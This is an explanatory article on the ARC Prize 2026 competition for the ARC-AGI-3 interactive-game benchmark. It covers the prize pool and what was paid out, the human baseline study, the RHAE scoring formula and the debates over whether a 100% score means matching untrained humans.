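# The $2M ARC Prize for matching untrained humans on ARC-AGI-3

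## What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a player, and who offers the prize

ARC-AGI-3 is a test for artificial intelligence made up of small video games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit in the United States, released it on 25 March 2026 and opened a competition, ARC Prize 2026, the same day. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the prize money at over $2 million. The headline of The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* simplifies this a little, because the $2 million covers two tests and an award for papers. The prize for matching humans is the $700,000 Grand Prize. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, it goes to the first eligible program to score 100%, which roughly means finishing every game in about as few moves as a competent person needs on a first try.

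### The Foundation and its idea of intelligence

François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize. Chollet wrote the programming library Keras and devised the first ARC test in 2019, and Knoop co-founded the software company Zapier. ARC Prize says it wants to guide researchers, industry and regulators. It describes its mission as finding tasks that are simple for people but hard for the best AI systems, measuring that gap and eventually closing it. It therefore builds tests in the hope that somebody will beat them, and then builds harder ones.

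The "AGI" in the name stands for artificial general intelligence, which has many competing definitions. The Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines it as the ability to pick up any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human does. By this definition, a person who works out an unfamiliar game in ten minutes shows more general intelligence than a program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games. A test of general intelligence therefore needs tasks that are new to the test-taker and a way to measure how efficiently the test-taker learns them.

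A player's efficiency could be measured by time, computing power, the amount of data seen or the risks taken along the way. The Foundation counts only the moves made in the game, a choice it calls opinionated in its paper. Moves are easy to compare between a person and a machine, but a program can run for as long and at as much expense as its operators allow between moves without lowering its score.

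The Foundation offers prize money because it believes that AGI will take more than scaling up today's models, and it wants many people trying new ideas in public. ARC Prize's listed goals for the 2026 competition include increasing the number of researchers exploring such ideas and making open-source progress towards AGI. The prizes go only to entrants who publish their methods.

### The first minutes of one game

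The Foundation calls each game an environment and gives it a four-character code, such as ls20, one of the environments that anyone can play. The designers also have longer, informal names for the games but keep them private because a name could give away the goal.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes the game's opening screen as a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A blue and orange square stands on a tiled floor, along with a small plus sign in white and light grey. A black box some distance directly above the square contains a blue shape, and a larger drawing of the same shape, turned another way, appears outside the playing area. The screen also shows a yellow bar and three small red squares, with no explanation of any of these elements.

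The player has four controls, for up, down, left and right. Pressing "up" moves the blue and orange square one tile up and slightly shortens the yellow bar. That one press shows that the player controls the square and that the bar counts the moves left. The plus sign takes longer to understand. Stepping on it changes the larger drawing, which is a kind of key that the player carries. Once the key matches the shape in the black box, the player can end the level by walking into the box. If the bar runs out first, the level starts again. A human needs about ten moves for all this.

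Pressing keys at random can work too. The Foundation mapped every state of this first level and calculated that a random player has a 1 in 355 chance of winning it. The designers tolerate such luck because the first level of every environment is a deliberately easy tutorial. For an environment to pass the automatic checks, its later levels had to stay unbeaten through a million random steps.

Those later levels add new rules to the old ones. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes ls20 in a 2025 preview version. The second level added items that refill the bar, the third made the colour of the key matter as well as its shape, and by the eighth the player could see only part of the board. The released version has seven levels, so the order may have changed. Across the test, difficulty is supposed to come from combining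 things the player has already learned, and each environment has at least six levels.

A person takes in much of this without noticing. In *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) tried to write a program for the preview games by hand, and about 80% of the code went on making sense of the picture. Even a function that counted the remaining moves relied on prior knowledge, such as that a row of coloured dots was a counter and would stay in place. When Sawtell-Rickson showed ChatGPT a screen from ls20 in July 2025, it mistook the three red squares for the buttons that close and minimise a window. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the mistake is a reasonable one for anyone who doesn't know what the screen shows.

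### The rules that all the games share

A program playing the games receives each frame as a grid of numbers instead of the picture a person sees. According to ARC Prize's *Game Schema*, the grid is at most 64 by 64, and each cell holds a whole number from 0 to 15 that stands for a colour. The games are turn-based, so nothing moves while the player thinks, but one move can set off a short animation that arrives as several frames.

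ARC Prize's *Actions* lists everything a player can do: four keys that usually stand for directions, a fifth whose effect depends on the game (it might rotate or pick up an object), a click on a chosen cell, an undo and a reset. The player knows which of these a game offers, but not which cells respond to a click. In ls20 there are four possible moves at any moment. In a click-based game there are 4,096, as Rudakov and colleagues point out, which is too many to try in every situation. For scoring, an action is a move that the program sends to the game. Reasoning, running code and looking back over old frames do not count.

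The designers also restricted what a player needs to know beforehand. The games draw on what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and bump into one another, that shapes have an inside and an outside, that things fall and bounce, and that some things act with a purpose. They contain no letters or numerals, no recognisable pictures of real things and no conventions such as green for "go". In theory, neither schooling nor training on most of the internet should give a player an edge. But to anyone who grew up with video games, a shrinking bar looks like a timer and three identical red squares look like three lives. Banwait built an agent that makes such guesses, but they did not help it much. On 23 other official games, its first guesses about what objects were for were right between 6% and 50% of the time, depending on the kind of object.

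The Foundation says that the games test four abilities, and all four appear in the first level of ls20.

- *Exploration* is getting information by acting, as when the player steps on the plus sign to see what happens.
- *Modelling* is turning what the player has seen into rules that predict what comes next (the plus sign changes the key, and each move shortens the bar).
- *Goal-setting* is deciding what to aim for when nobody has said. Here the player has to conclude that the black box is the place to get to.
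- *Planning and execution* is finding a route that visits the plus sign and then the box before the bar runs out, and changing it when something unexpected happens.

The score does not separate the four, so a failed level does not show which of them was missing. The list may also be incomplete. The designers wanted the difficulty to come from reasoning, not perception, which is one reason the games are turn-based. Banwait argues that perception still comes first for language models. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the first level of ls20 as raw numbers, it made 200 to 300 moves and never finished. When it was given the same level as a picture, it needed between 12 and 24. Banwait ran the comparison only once, so the exact figures mean little, but a gap of that size is hard to attribute to chance.

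### Agents, harnesses and Kaggle

That comparison used the same model and changed only what the model received. People who work on ARC-AGI-3 call the whole program that plays the *agent*. It consists of a model and the software around it, called the *harness*, which feeds the model each frame, keeps a memory of what has happened and passes the model's moves to the game.

Banwait's agent uses an *open-weight model* from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and run the model on their own machine. Models such as GPT and Claude can be used only through their makers' servers.

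The competition takes place on Kaggle, a Google-owned website that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants upload their agent, and Kaggle runs it on its own computers against games the entrants have never seen. The agent has no internet connection during the run, so it cannot use GPT, Claude or any other model that runs on a company's servers. Entrants have to use an open-weight model or one they trained themselves.

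### Three sets of environments

The launch announcement spoke of hundreds of environments. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, counts 135 in the finished test and divides them into three sets.

The *public set* has 25 environments, including ls20. It is meant to show people what the games are like, and the designers chose clear, fun and comparatively easy games for it. Since anyone can study these games, a high score on them proves little. The Foundation demonstrated this by releasing a program that scores 100% on the public set just by replaying human players' moves.

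The *semi-private set* has 55 environments, which the Foundation uses to test commercial models. It is called "semi-private" because each test requires sending the games to the servers of OpenAI, Google and others, with a small risk that they leak. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on this set, in a run that cost $26,000.

The *fully private set*, another 55 environments, is for the competition. The Foundation shares it with very few partners, and agents play it only on Kaggle's sealed machines.

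Both hidden sets are much harder than the public one, for both people and machines, and deliberately use a wider range of rules, few of which appear in the public games. The Foundation had come to distrust tests whose hidden part resembles the public part, because a developer can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train a model on them until little in the hidden part is new to it. It suspects that this happened to its earlier tests, by accident or by design. When it examined Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning included the correct colours for the numbers in a grid, although the prompt had neither supplied that colour code nor mentioned ARC.

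The designers also tried to keep the games different from one another. For each pair of games they compared, they measured the length of one program that solves both against the combined length of two programs that each solve one. If the shared program was at most half as long, the games were probably too similar.

Banwait's agent scored 63.5% in a single pass over the public games but 16.53% on the hidden games. The difference between the sets accounts for only part of that drop, because the two scores weight levels differently and Kaggle's nine-hour limit leaves less time per game across 55 games than across 25. Even so, anyone who practises on the public set should expect a much lower score in the contest.

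When the test came out in March, none of the frontier models (the strongest commercial systems of the day) reached 1%. The best result in the technical paper was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The competition results followed on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56% and that the Grand Prize remained unclaimed.

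## What the $2M is for, and what was paid out

The unclaimed $700,000 was a little over a third of the advertised prize money. No team could have won the full $2 million with an ARC-AGI-3 agent. A team that scored 100%, finished first and took both mid-competition awards would have won $790,000, assuming the Foundation let teams combine these prizes.

The words "any AI" in The Decoder's headline were also too broad. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one of the Foundation's test setups, but models that run on their makers' servers were ineligible for the Grand Prize.

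### The prize pool

The competition has three tracks: ARC-AGI-3, the older ARC-AGI-2, and papers about either. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are static. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a program submits two answers for each new grid and gets the point if either is exactly right.

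The amounts below come from the Foundation's pages for the two tests and from ARC Prize's *Paper Prize*.

| Track | Award | Amount | Condition | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Grand Prize | $700,000 | First eligible agent to score 100% | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Top scores | $75,000 ($40,000, $15,000, $10,000, $5,000, $5,000) | Five best final scores | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Milestone 1 | $37,500 ($25,000, $10,000, $2,500) | Three best agents already open source by 30 June | Yes |
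| ARC-AGI-3 | Milestone 2 | $37,500 ($25,000, $10,000, $2,500) | Three best agents already open source by 30 September | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Progress prizes | $275,000 ($75,000, $50,000, $40,000, $35,000, $25,000, $20,000, $15,000, $15,000) | First eight places | No minimum score |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Write-up award | $275,000 | Best written account of a solution | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Bonus | $150,000 | First eligible solution to score at least 85% | No |
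| Papers | Top papers | $75,000 ($50,000, $20,000, $5,000) | Three best papers | Yes |
| Papers | Outstanding papers | $375,000 | Judges' score above 4.5 out of 5, at the Foundation's discretion | No |
| **All** | | **$2,000,000** | | |

The $2M consists of $850,000 for the ARC-AGI-3 track, $700,000 for the ARC-AGI-2 track and $450,000 for papers. In its launch announcement, ARC Prize described two competitions instead of three tracks, but the money was the same, since every paper has to accompany an entry in one of the two competitions.

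On its prize pages, the Foundation calls only $225,000 "guaranteed", covering the prizes for top scores, milestones and top papers. In the launch announcement, it also guaranteed the ARC-AGI-2 write-up award, and the progress prizes had no minimum score. An entrant could therefore reasonably count on the Foundation paying out $775,000. The remaining $1,225,000 depended on a perfect score, on a program reaching 85%, or on judges finding papers good enough.

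The Foundation also calls the write-up award a "Grand Prize", so it can be confused with the separate $700,000 prize. Judges mark each write-up from 0 to 5 on six criteria, and the one with the highest average wins, whatever its program scored on the leaderboard. In a draft of the competition page from 19 March, six days before the launch, the Foundation offered $425,000 for the top score, subject to an interview and to conditions on the type of solution, and a $200,000 bonus for passing 85%. By June the first-place prize had fallen to $75,000, and the write-up award was worth $275,000.

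A paper can qualify for the paper track with a low-scoring entry, but the entry's leaderboard result still counts as accuracy, one of the six criteria judges mark. The other five are how widely the method applies, how far it advances the field, how well the paper explains why it works, how complete the account is and how new the idea is. If the overall score is the average of the six, a paper with full marks on the other five would still need more than 2 out of 5 for accuracy to score above 4.5. The Foundation does not share the marks, so authors cannot check how close they came to the $375,000 pool.

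### The calendar

The dates for 2026 were:

- 25 March: the competition opened.
- 30 June: first ARC-AGI-3 milestone.
- 30 September: second ARC-AGI-3 milestone.
- 2 November: last day for submissions.
- 8 November: last day for papers.
- 4 December: results.

Teams competing for the ARC-AGI-2 write-up award had a separate deadline, seven days after submissions closed.

To win the $25,000 milestone prize in June, a team had to publish its agent with four months of the contest left, so rivals could copy it. When ARC Prize announced the first winners, it advised newcomers to copy one of the winning entries and improve on it. Tufa Labs won the $25,000, an entrant called Reki won $10,000 and Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad won $2,500. Publishing early does not seem to have hurt Tufa Labs, which went on to win the track. A team with a narrower lead, or one that relied on a single trick others could quickly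 copy, might sensibly have waited.

### What happens to money that nobody wins

If nobody wins the $700,000 Grand Prize, ARC Prize says it "will continue during the next annual competition". For the ARC-AGI-2 bonus, the Foundation wrote only that it intended to carry the money forward to 2027.

In that sentence, ARC Prize promises a Grand Prize next time but doesn't fix the amount, the test or the score needed to win. The terms have changed before. In 2025, ARC Prize offered $700,000 for a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2, with the same sentence about continuing the prize. The winning score that year was 24.03%, so the prize went unclaimed. In 2026 there was again a $700,000 Grand Prize, but it required 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-2 track also had $700,000, split into smaller awards. Either sum could be seen as a continuation of the old prize, but the terms were different in both cases. Reaching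 85% on ARC-AGI-2 now earned a $150,000 bonus instead of the full $700,000.

Faisal reports that the Foundation is already developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. A team that came close to 100% in 2026 therefore cannot assume that its agent will compete for the same prize the next year.

The second clause that matters to entrants covers every award. Prizes are at the "sole discretion" of ARC Prize Inc., subject to a review by its technical team, and the Foundation may give "more or fewer awards" depending on the submissions and on what it calls the spirit of the prize. This is hard to reconcile with the word "guaranteed". The natural reading is that the guaranteed awards require no minimum score, but the Foundation can reject an entry that it thinks breaks the rules or goes against the purpose of the contest. Read strictly, though, the clause would give it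 much wider discretion, including to pay people whom the published conditions do not cover, as it may have done in 2026.

### The results, and the bonus that four teams shared

The contest was much larger than the one before it. Faisal counts 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries across the two Kaggle contests. ARC Prize (2025) reported 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries for 2025, when there was only one contest. Some of the growth may come from counting teams twice if they entered both contests, as the two leading teams did. The average team submitted between ten and twelve entries in either year, so almost all of the increase in entries came from more teams. The paper track drew 708 submissions. Faisal compares this with 90 in 2024, but 90 is the Foundation's figure for 2025. The 2024 figure was 47.

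The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won, and Tufa Labs came second. Four teams passed 85%. These scores are on the hidden puzzles that decide the prizes, and the programs ran without an internet connection. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The leaderboard uses different puzzles from those behind the 2025 winner's 24.03%, so the two scores are only loosely comparable, but the result suggests how much the field had improved. On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs came first and Fields Model second.

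According to the competition page, the $150,000 bonus was for the *first* eligible solution to reach 85%. Faisal reports that all four teams shared it but doesn't say why. The amount matches the June rules, not the $200,000 in the March draft, so outdated terms don't explain why the teams shared the bonus.

The most likely explanation is how the contest reveals its scores. While a contest is running, the leaderboard shows results on one hidden set of puzzles. The prizes depend on another, the private evaluation set, and the Foundation releases those scores only after entrants have published their solutions. In 2025 it said that it would report them once, after the contest closed. If four teams learn at the same time that they have passed 85%, none of them has visibly got there first. The Foundation could have ranked them by submission time, but that would reward a team for uploading a few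 hours earlier, which has little to do with the aims of the prize. The discretion clause also allowed sharing, and the 2025 rules had set a precedent by dividing the 85% prize among up to five teams.

This explanation is an inference from the rules, and the Foundation may have had another reason. The question still matters for anyone trying for the $700,000, because that prize also goes to the "first" eligible agent. It would arise again, with far more money at stake, if two agents both reached 100% in the final scoring.

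### Who got the money

The Foundation awarded nearly $1 million, by Faisal's account, and Chen received roughly $450,000 of it. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reported that Chen had won "the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize". This must be the ARC-AGI-2 award, since the $700,000 is still unclaimed. Both reports tie that Grand Prize to the score, which was how it worked in 2025. But under the published 2026 rules, passing 85% earned a share of the bonus, and the larger award was for the write-up.

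Chen's total fits those rules fairly well. First place on ARC-AGI-2 was worth $75,000, the write-up award $275,000 and second place on ARC-AGI-3 $15,000. An equal quarter of the bonus would add $37,500, for a total of $402,500. The remaining $50,000 or so would have to come from other awards, and Faisal mentions the paper track as one source of Chen's winnings. The $50,000 first prize for papers went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, so the remainder could have come from a lower-placed paper prize or a grant from the outstanding papers pool.

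Tufa Labs also did well, though at a much lower level. Based on the published amounts, its two placings and June milestone prize total $115,000, before any share of the bonus.

The awards without a minimum score come to $775,000, and the bonus brings that to $925,000. If the Foundation paid all of these in full, "nearly $1 million" leaves at most about $75,000 for outstanding papers, out of a pool of $375,000. The Foundation therefore probably kept about $300,000 set aside for papers, in addition to the $700,000 that nobody won. The rollover sentence does not cover that $300,000.

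## How an agent's play is compared with that of untrained humans

The $700,000 depended on a single percentage, which the Foundation calculates by comparing an agent's moves with those of members of the public who played the same games once, without instructions. The meaning of 100% therefore depends on how well those people played and which of them set the standard.

### The human study

The Foundation tested people at a centre in San Francisco on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. For ARC-AGI-2 it had brought in hundreds of people at a time, every two or three months, but the game designers needed quicker feedback. The participants varied in age, income, education and occupation. The Foundation didn't choose them for their skill at puzzles or mention ARC Prize or AI to them.

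Each session lasted 90 minutes. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* puts the base payment at about $130, plus $5 for each environment solved. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, gives a base of $115 to $140. Participants got through about nine environments per session on average, with one attempt at each. They could restart their current level but could not return to one they had finished. The Foundation asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on an environment and cut them off after 30.

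People and models received the same list of available moves and the same short prompt to win the game. The prompt did not mention saving moves, and the $5 bonus rewarded finishing, regardless of the number of moves. Some people still restarted a level after seeing the solution so they could play it more efficiently. But most had no obvious reason to save moves, whereas anyone building an agent for the contest knows that every move counts. This probably makes the human standard a little easier to match.

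The Foundation recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 participants at 414 candidate environments, or almost 428 hours of play. It gives the number of participants as 458 with the released data, and does not explain the difference. It excluded the sessions of a few people who rushed through, abandoning hard games to collect the bonus on easy ones. It also ignored attempts of 30 actions or fewer. Both exclusions make sense if the aim is to see what people can do when they try, but they also remove some of the worst results.

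Most people who failed gave up well before the time limit. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes and the median successful one 8.1. The human completion rates therefore reflect patience as well as ability, whereas boredom does not affect an agent's.

An environment could enter the test only if at least two people, working independently, finished every level without having seen it before. According to the technical paper, exactly ten people tried each environment. When too few succeeded, the designers watched replays to see where players had got stuck, then revised the environment. About a third of the candidate environments made it into the finished test.

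### How many people finished

The Foundation has released step-by-step replays of people playing the 25 public environments. The player finished every level in 145 of the 342 plays (42%). The table lists six of the environments and the total for all 25.

| Environment | Levels | Plays | Finished every level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 9 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| ls20 | 7 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
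| lp85 | 8 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| **All 25** | **183** | **342** | **145** | **42%** |

In 15 of the 25 environments, fewer than half the players finished. The many plays of lp85 lower the overall completion rate slightly, but it is still only 45% without them. The number of plays also shows that "exactly ten" was not a strict rule, at least for the public set.

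Some of the players who failed to finish a game had understood much of it. In bp35, at least ten of the 14 players completed six or more of the nine levels, but only two completed all nine. In cd82, eight of the 11 players finished, and the other three got no further than level 2. ARC Prize attributes this to a difficult start, since most people who got past that point went on to finish.

The number of actions also varies widely from level to level. In an environment called vc33, level 1 takes people fewer than five actions and level 6 takes about 50. ARC Prize's chart of human play in the three public games of its 2025 preview stops at 600 actions, although some people needed more. The players were visitors to its website, and some might have practised anonymously before logging in, so ARC Prize did not use their results for scoring and promised a controlled study with more than 200 participants.

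The controlled study gives three reference points for each level. The lowest is an estimate of the fewest actions that someone who already knows the rules would need. The second is the best result anyone achieved on a first run, and the difference between these two is roughly the number of actions it takes to find out how the game works. The third and most lenient is the human baseline, which the Foundation uses for scoring.

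### The baseline before and after April

For each level, the Foundation ranks everyone who completed it by the number of actions they used and takes the median count as the baseline. If an even number of people completed the level, it uses the higher of the two middle counts, which it calls the upper median. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives examples with four and five people, and the third-place count is the baseline in both.

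If five people complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 38 and 60 actions, the baseline is the median, 30. The ranking excludes anyone who gave up on the level, so the "median human" in the Foundation's reports is the median among those who succeeded. The baseline can also come from a different person on each level, and possibly nobody matched it throughout a game.

The rule was stricter at launch. The Decoder reported in March that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, with the best left out as a possible outlier. In the example above, that would have been 24 actions. ARC Prize switched to the median on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The version of the technical paper dated 20 April uses the upper median, so a March copy with the same title defines human performance differently.

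The Foundation gave two reasons for changing the scoring. First, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest actions. With such a tight baseline, one piece of luck could largely determine the score. Second, a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%, because the extra efficiency did not count. The Foundation therefore also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%.

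The change of baseline substantially raises the score of an agent that plays nearly as well as people do. An agent that needs 36 actions in the example would have scored 44% under the March rule and scores 69% under the new one. But on a level that only two or three people completed, the second-best player is also the upper median, so the baseline stays the same. Going by the released plays, this applies to the final level of five public environments, including bp35 and sp80, and final levels carry the most weight.

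According to ARC Prize, the two changes together shifted scores by about half a percentage point on average, for both people and AI. That is believable for the March models, which rarely completed a level, but surprisingly small for people, since the middle player in the example would have gone from 64% to 100% on that level. ARC Prize does not explain how it calculated the average, so entrants can't rely on the half-point figure to convert an old score into a new one.

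On the same day, the Foundation also republished 15 of the 25 public games in new versions. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) added up the baselines for each game's levels and compared the totals for the old and new versions. By this measure, two games became easier and two stayed about the same, so the totals for the other 11 presumably rose. A higher total does not show that the game itself became longer, because the median player is slower than the second-best and the new rule alone would have raised the totals.

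Results from before and after 14 April are therefore not comparable. *OPINE-World* (2026) left two earlier systems out of its main comparison for this reason. Anyone quoting a score on the public set should also give the game versions, which the official scorecards record.

### From action counts to a percentage

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, pronounced "ray". The calculation starts with one level. If *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the agent took, the level score is:

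level score = (*h* / *a*)², with a maximum of 1.15

An agent that matches the baseline number of actions on a level scores 100%. One that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An agent scores 0% on any level it does not complete.

The technical paper mistakenly applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring in this formula. That would allow a level score of 1.3225, but the text next to the formula correctly gives the maximum as 115%. *OPINE-World* checked the official scorecards and found that squaring comes before the limit. *VISTA* (2026), which used the Foundation's own scoring program, gives the formula in the same order. An agent therefore reaches the maximum with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer actions doesn't raise its score on that level.

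The next step combines the levels of one environment. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on up to level *n*. The environment score is the weighted average of the level scores:

weighted average = (1 × score₁ + 2 × score₂ + … + *n* × score*ₙ*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

There is one more limit. If the agent completes only the first *k* levels, its environment score cannot exceed those levels' share of the total weight:

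limit = (1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

The environment score is the smaller of the two numbers, and RHAE is the plain average over all the environments. The examples in the technical paper have five levels, but the public environments have six to ten.

Here is a made-up environment with five levels, in which the agent fails the last one.

| Level | Baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
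|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **15** | **5.5** |

The environment score is 5.5/15, or 36.7%. The limit for completing four levels out of five is 10/15, or 66.7%, so it doesn't lower this score. If the agent had played the first four levels fast enough to earn 1.15 on each, the weighted average would be 76.7%, and the limit would reduce the score to 66.7%.

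If the agent in this example completed level 5 in 100 actions, twice the baseline, its score would rise to 45%. Matching the baseline on level 2 instead would raise it to 46.7%. Completing a late level inefficiently can therefore add less to the score than playing an early level well, even though late levels have the largest weights. In a seven-level game like ls20, level 1 accounts for only 3.6% of the score, so an agent loses little by exploring there if what it learns saves moves later.

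An agent cannot learn the game on one run and then start again with its action count at zero. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a reset counts as an action and restarts only the current level. In ARC Prize's competition mode, which Kaggle enforces, an agent can open each environment only once, and a request to restart the whole game restarts only the current level.

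When the Foundation tests commercial models, it also saves money by stopping a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, which can affect the score. The technical paper gives the example of an agent that takes 100 actions against a baseline of 10, but in these tests the Foundation would have stopped that agent at 50.

The Foundation calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed at more than five times the baseline would be worth less than 4%. But levels unlock in order, so a model that is stopped also misses every later level. A model that struggled with a new rule on level 3 but would have played the rest well would lose much more than the Foundation suggests. It is unclear how often this happens.

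### Different ways to score 72.56%

Very different agents can get nearly the same RHAE score. An agent could match Tufa Labs' winning 72.56% by completing every level of every environment with about 17% more actions than the baseline, since 1/1.174² is roughly 0.7256. Another could get almost the same score by matching the baseline in 40 of the 55 environments and completing no levels in the other 15.

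The first of these agents understands every game but is slightly inefficient, while the second fails completin more than a quarter of them. Their developers would need to work on different things, but they couldn't tell which from the score alone. Publishing the number of completed levels beside the score would distinguish the two cases.

Two agents can both score 100% even if one used far fewer actions, because the score for each level and each environment is capped. *VISTA* therefore reports the total number of actions alongside RHAE.

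### Does 100% mean matching untrained humans?

An agent can score 100% without matching the median human's efficiency on every level. *Witness* (2026) points out that faster play on one level can make up for slower play on another in the same environment, though nothing can make up for an unfinished level. ARC Prize is therefore slightly too strict when it writes that an agent with 100% has beaten every level of every environment at or above the median human's efficiency.

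If an agent earns the maximum of 1.15 on each of the first six levels of a seven-level environment, it can use about 35% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%. It can't carry any surplus over to the next environment, because each environment's score is capped at 100%.

The target is otherwise strict. An agent that played perfectly except for failing the last level of one seven-level environment would score about 99.5% and miss the Grand Prize.

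The people in San Francisco met this standard only as a group. At least two of them finished each environment, and the median participant on each level set the baseline. No participant could have finished all 135 environments, or even the 55 in one hidden set, because a session covered only about nine. Even on the easier public environments, most attempts ended before the last level was finished.

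The released data allow a rough estimate of what an ordinary participant would have scored. Five public environments (ar25, ft09, ka59, r11l and vc33) had exactly ten plays each, and ARC Prize lists how many levels every player completed. If these players had matched the baseline on every level they completed, their average RHAE would have been 67%. This is an upper limit, because some players were slower and the cap on environment scores means that faster play could not have raised the average further. People also did better than usual in these five environments, finishing 28 of 50 plays (56%), compared with 42% across the public set.

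momom2, a pseudonymous forum writer, estimated the human average at between 40% and 80% by reading values off the Foundation's charts with help from Claude. The completion data make the upper end of that range unlikely. The average is probably below two-thirds on the public set, and there is no obvious reason for it to be higher on the hidden sets, which are harder for people too.

The Decoder's phrase "matches untrained humans" therefore understates what an agent had to do to win the $700,000. An agent could play better than the typical person in the study and still score far below 100%. The winning agent, which scored 72.56%, may have done so, although nobody has published an average human score for the same 55 environments.

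The phrase could also make the standard sound more exclusive than it is. On any level, at least half of the people who completed it used no more actions than the baseline, and the best used fewer. An agent that scores 100% has matched competent first-time players but has not shown that it can beat the best ones.

### Arguments about the measure

The launch comparison used different measures for humans and AI. In the technical paper's summary, the Foundation compared humans, who "can solve 100% of the environments", with AI systems, which scored below 1%. The human figure is the share of environments that at least two people finished. The AI figure is RHAE, which also takes efficiency into account and averages over every environment. The Decoder warned at the time that the human and AI scores were not on the same scale.

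momom2 went further and accused the Foundation of choosing its measures to guarantee a high human score and a low AI score. The complaint about the comparison is fair. But if the average person would have scored somewhere around half, and the best commercial model scored 0.50%, the gap in March was still enormous.

#### Squaring

The formula made the March models look weaker than a simpler one would have. An agent that completes only the first two levels of a seven-level environment, taking three times as many actions as the baseline on each, has an RHAE of 1.2%. Without the squaring and the level weights, it would score 9.5%. ARC Prize added both features to its toolkit on 9 March, only 16 days before the launch.

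The Foundation uses squaring because it thinks an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person should get less than half the marks. It wants to separate agents that work out the rules from those that try everything until something works, and squaring widens the gap between their scores. It gives later levels more weight on the grounds that they usually take a real understanding of the game, while an agent can sometimes complete an early level by luck.

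momom2 sees no justification for the squared penalty and thinks that the score carries little information until an agent is close to human efficiency. In practice, momom2 argues, the result is almost a yes-or-no answer to whether an agent matches the best human. This last part does not hold up. The baseline is a median, and agents do get scores in the middle of the range. ARC Prize recorded results between 17.5% and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in its Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the model was set to do.

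The objection to squaring is also weaker for the strongest models. ARC Prize had expected them to solve games but explore far more than people do. It found instead that once a model understands a game, it usually plays within the range of human efficiency. Squaring changes an agent's score very little if the agent either fails a level or completes it at close to the baseline. It has a much larger effect on the score of an agent that searches by trial and error.

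#### Counting only actions

The comparison leaves out time and computing costs, which favours the agent. A person has 20 to 30 minutes for a game and no scratch pad or code interpreter. Between moves, an agent can write a simulation of the game, try thousands of sequences of moves in it and submit the best one, which is the only one counted.

The ARC Prize Foundation counts actions partly because they make comparison easy. It also argues that most tests of efficiency measure only the computing resources used, whereas this one measures how much contact with an unfamiliar environment an agent needed. Each action brings new information about the game and carries a risk of losing progress, so an agent that needs few actions has learned from little experience. That is a good reason to count actions, but it doesn't show that the other resources an agent uses are unimportant.

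ARC Prize publishes the cost of a run beside its score on the leaderboard, and has compared this cost with that of human play. Participants were paid $115 for a session of nine games, or about $12.78 per game, before bonuses. GPT-6 Astra's run in the Standard harness cost about $475 per environment. Most of the human cost is payment for the participant's time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a participant's brain uses in a whole session would cost about 0.6 cents if bought as electricity.

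#### The size of the panel

About ten people played each environment, and only some of them reached the later levels, so one player more or less can change the median baseline a lot. momom2 noticed the result in the Foundation's chart of optimal and human play, where the baseline is close to the fewest possible actions on some levels and well above that minimum on others. Equally good play can therefore earn quite different scores on two levels.

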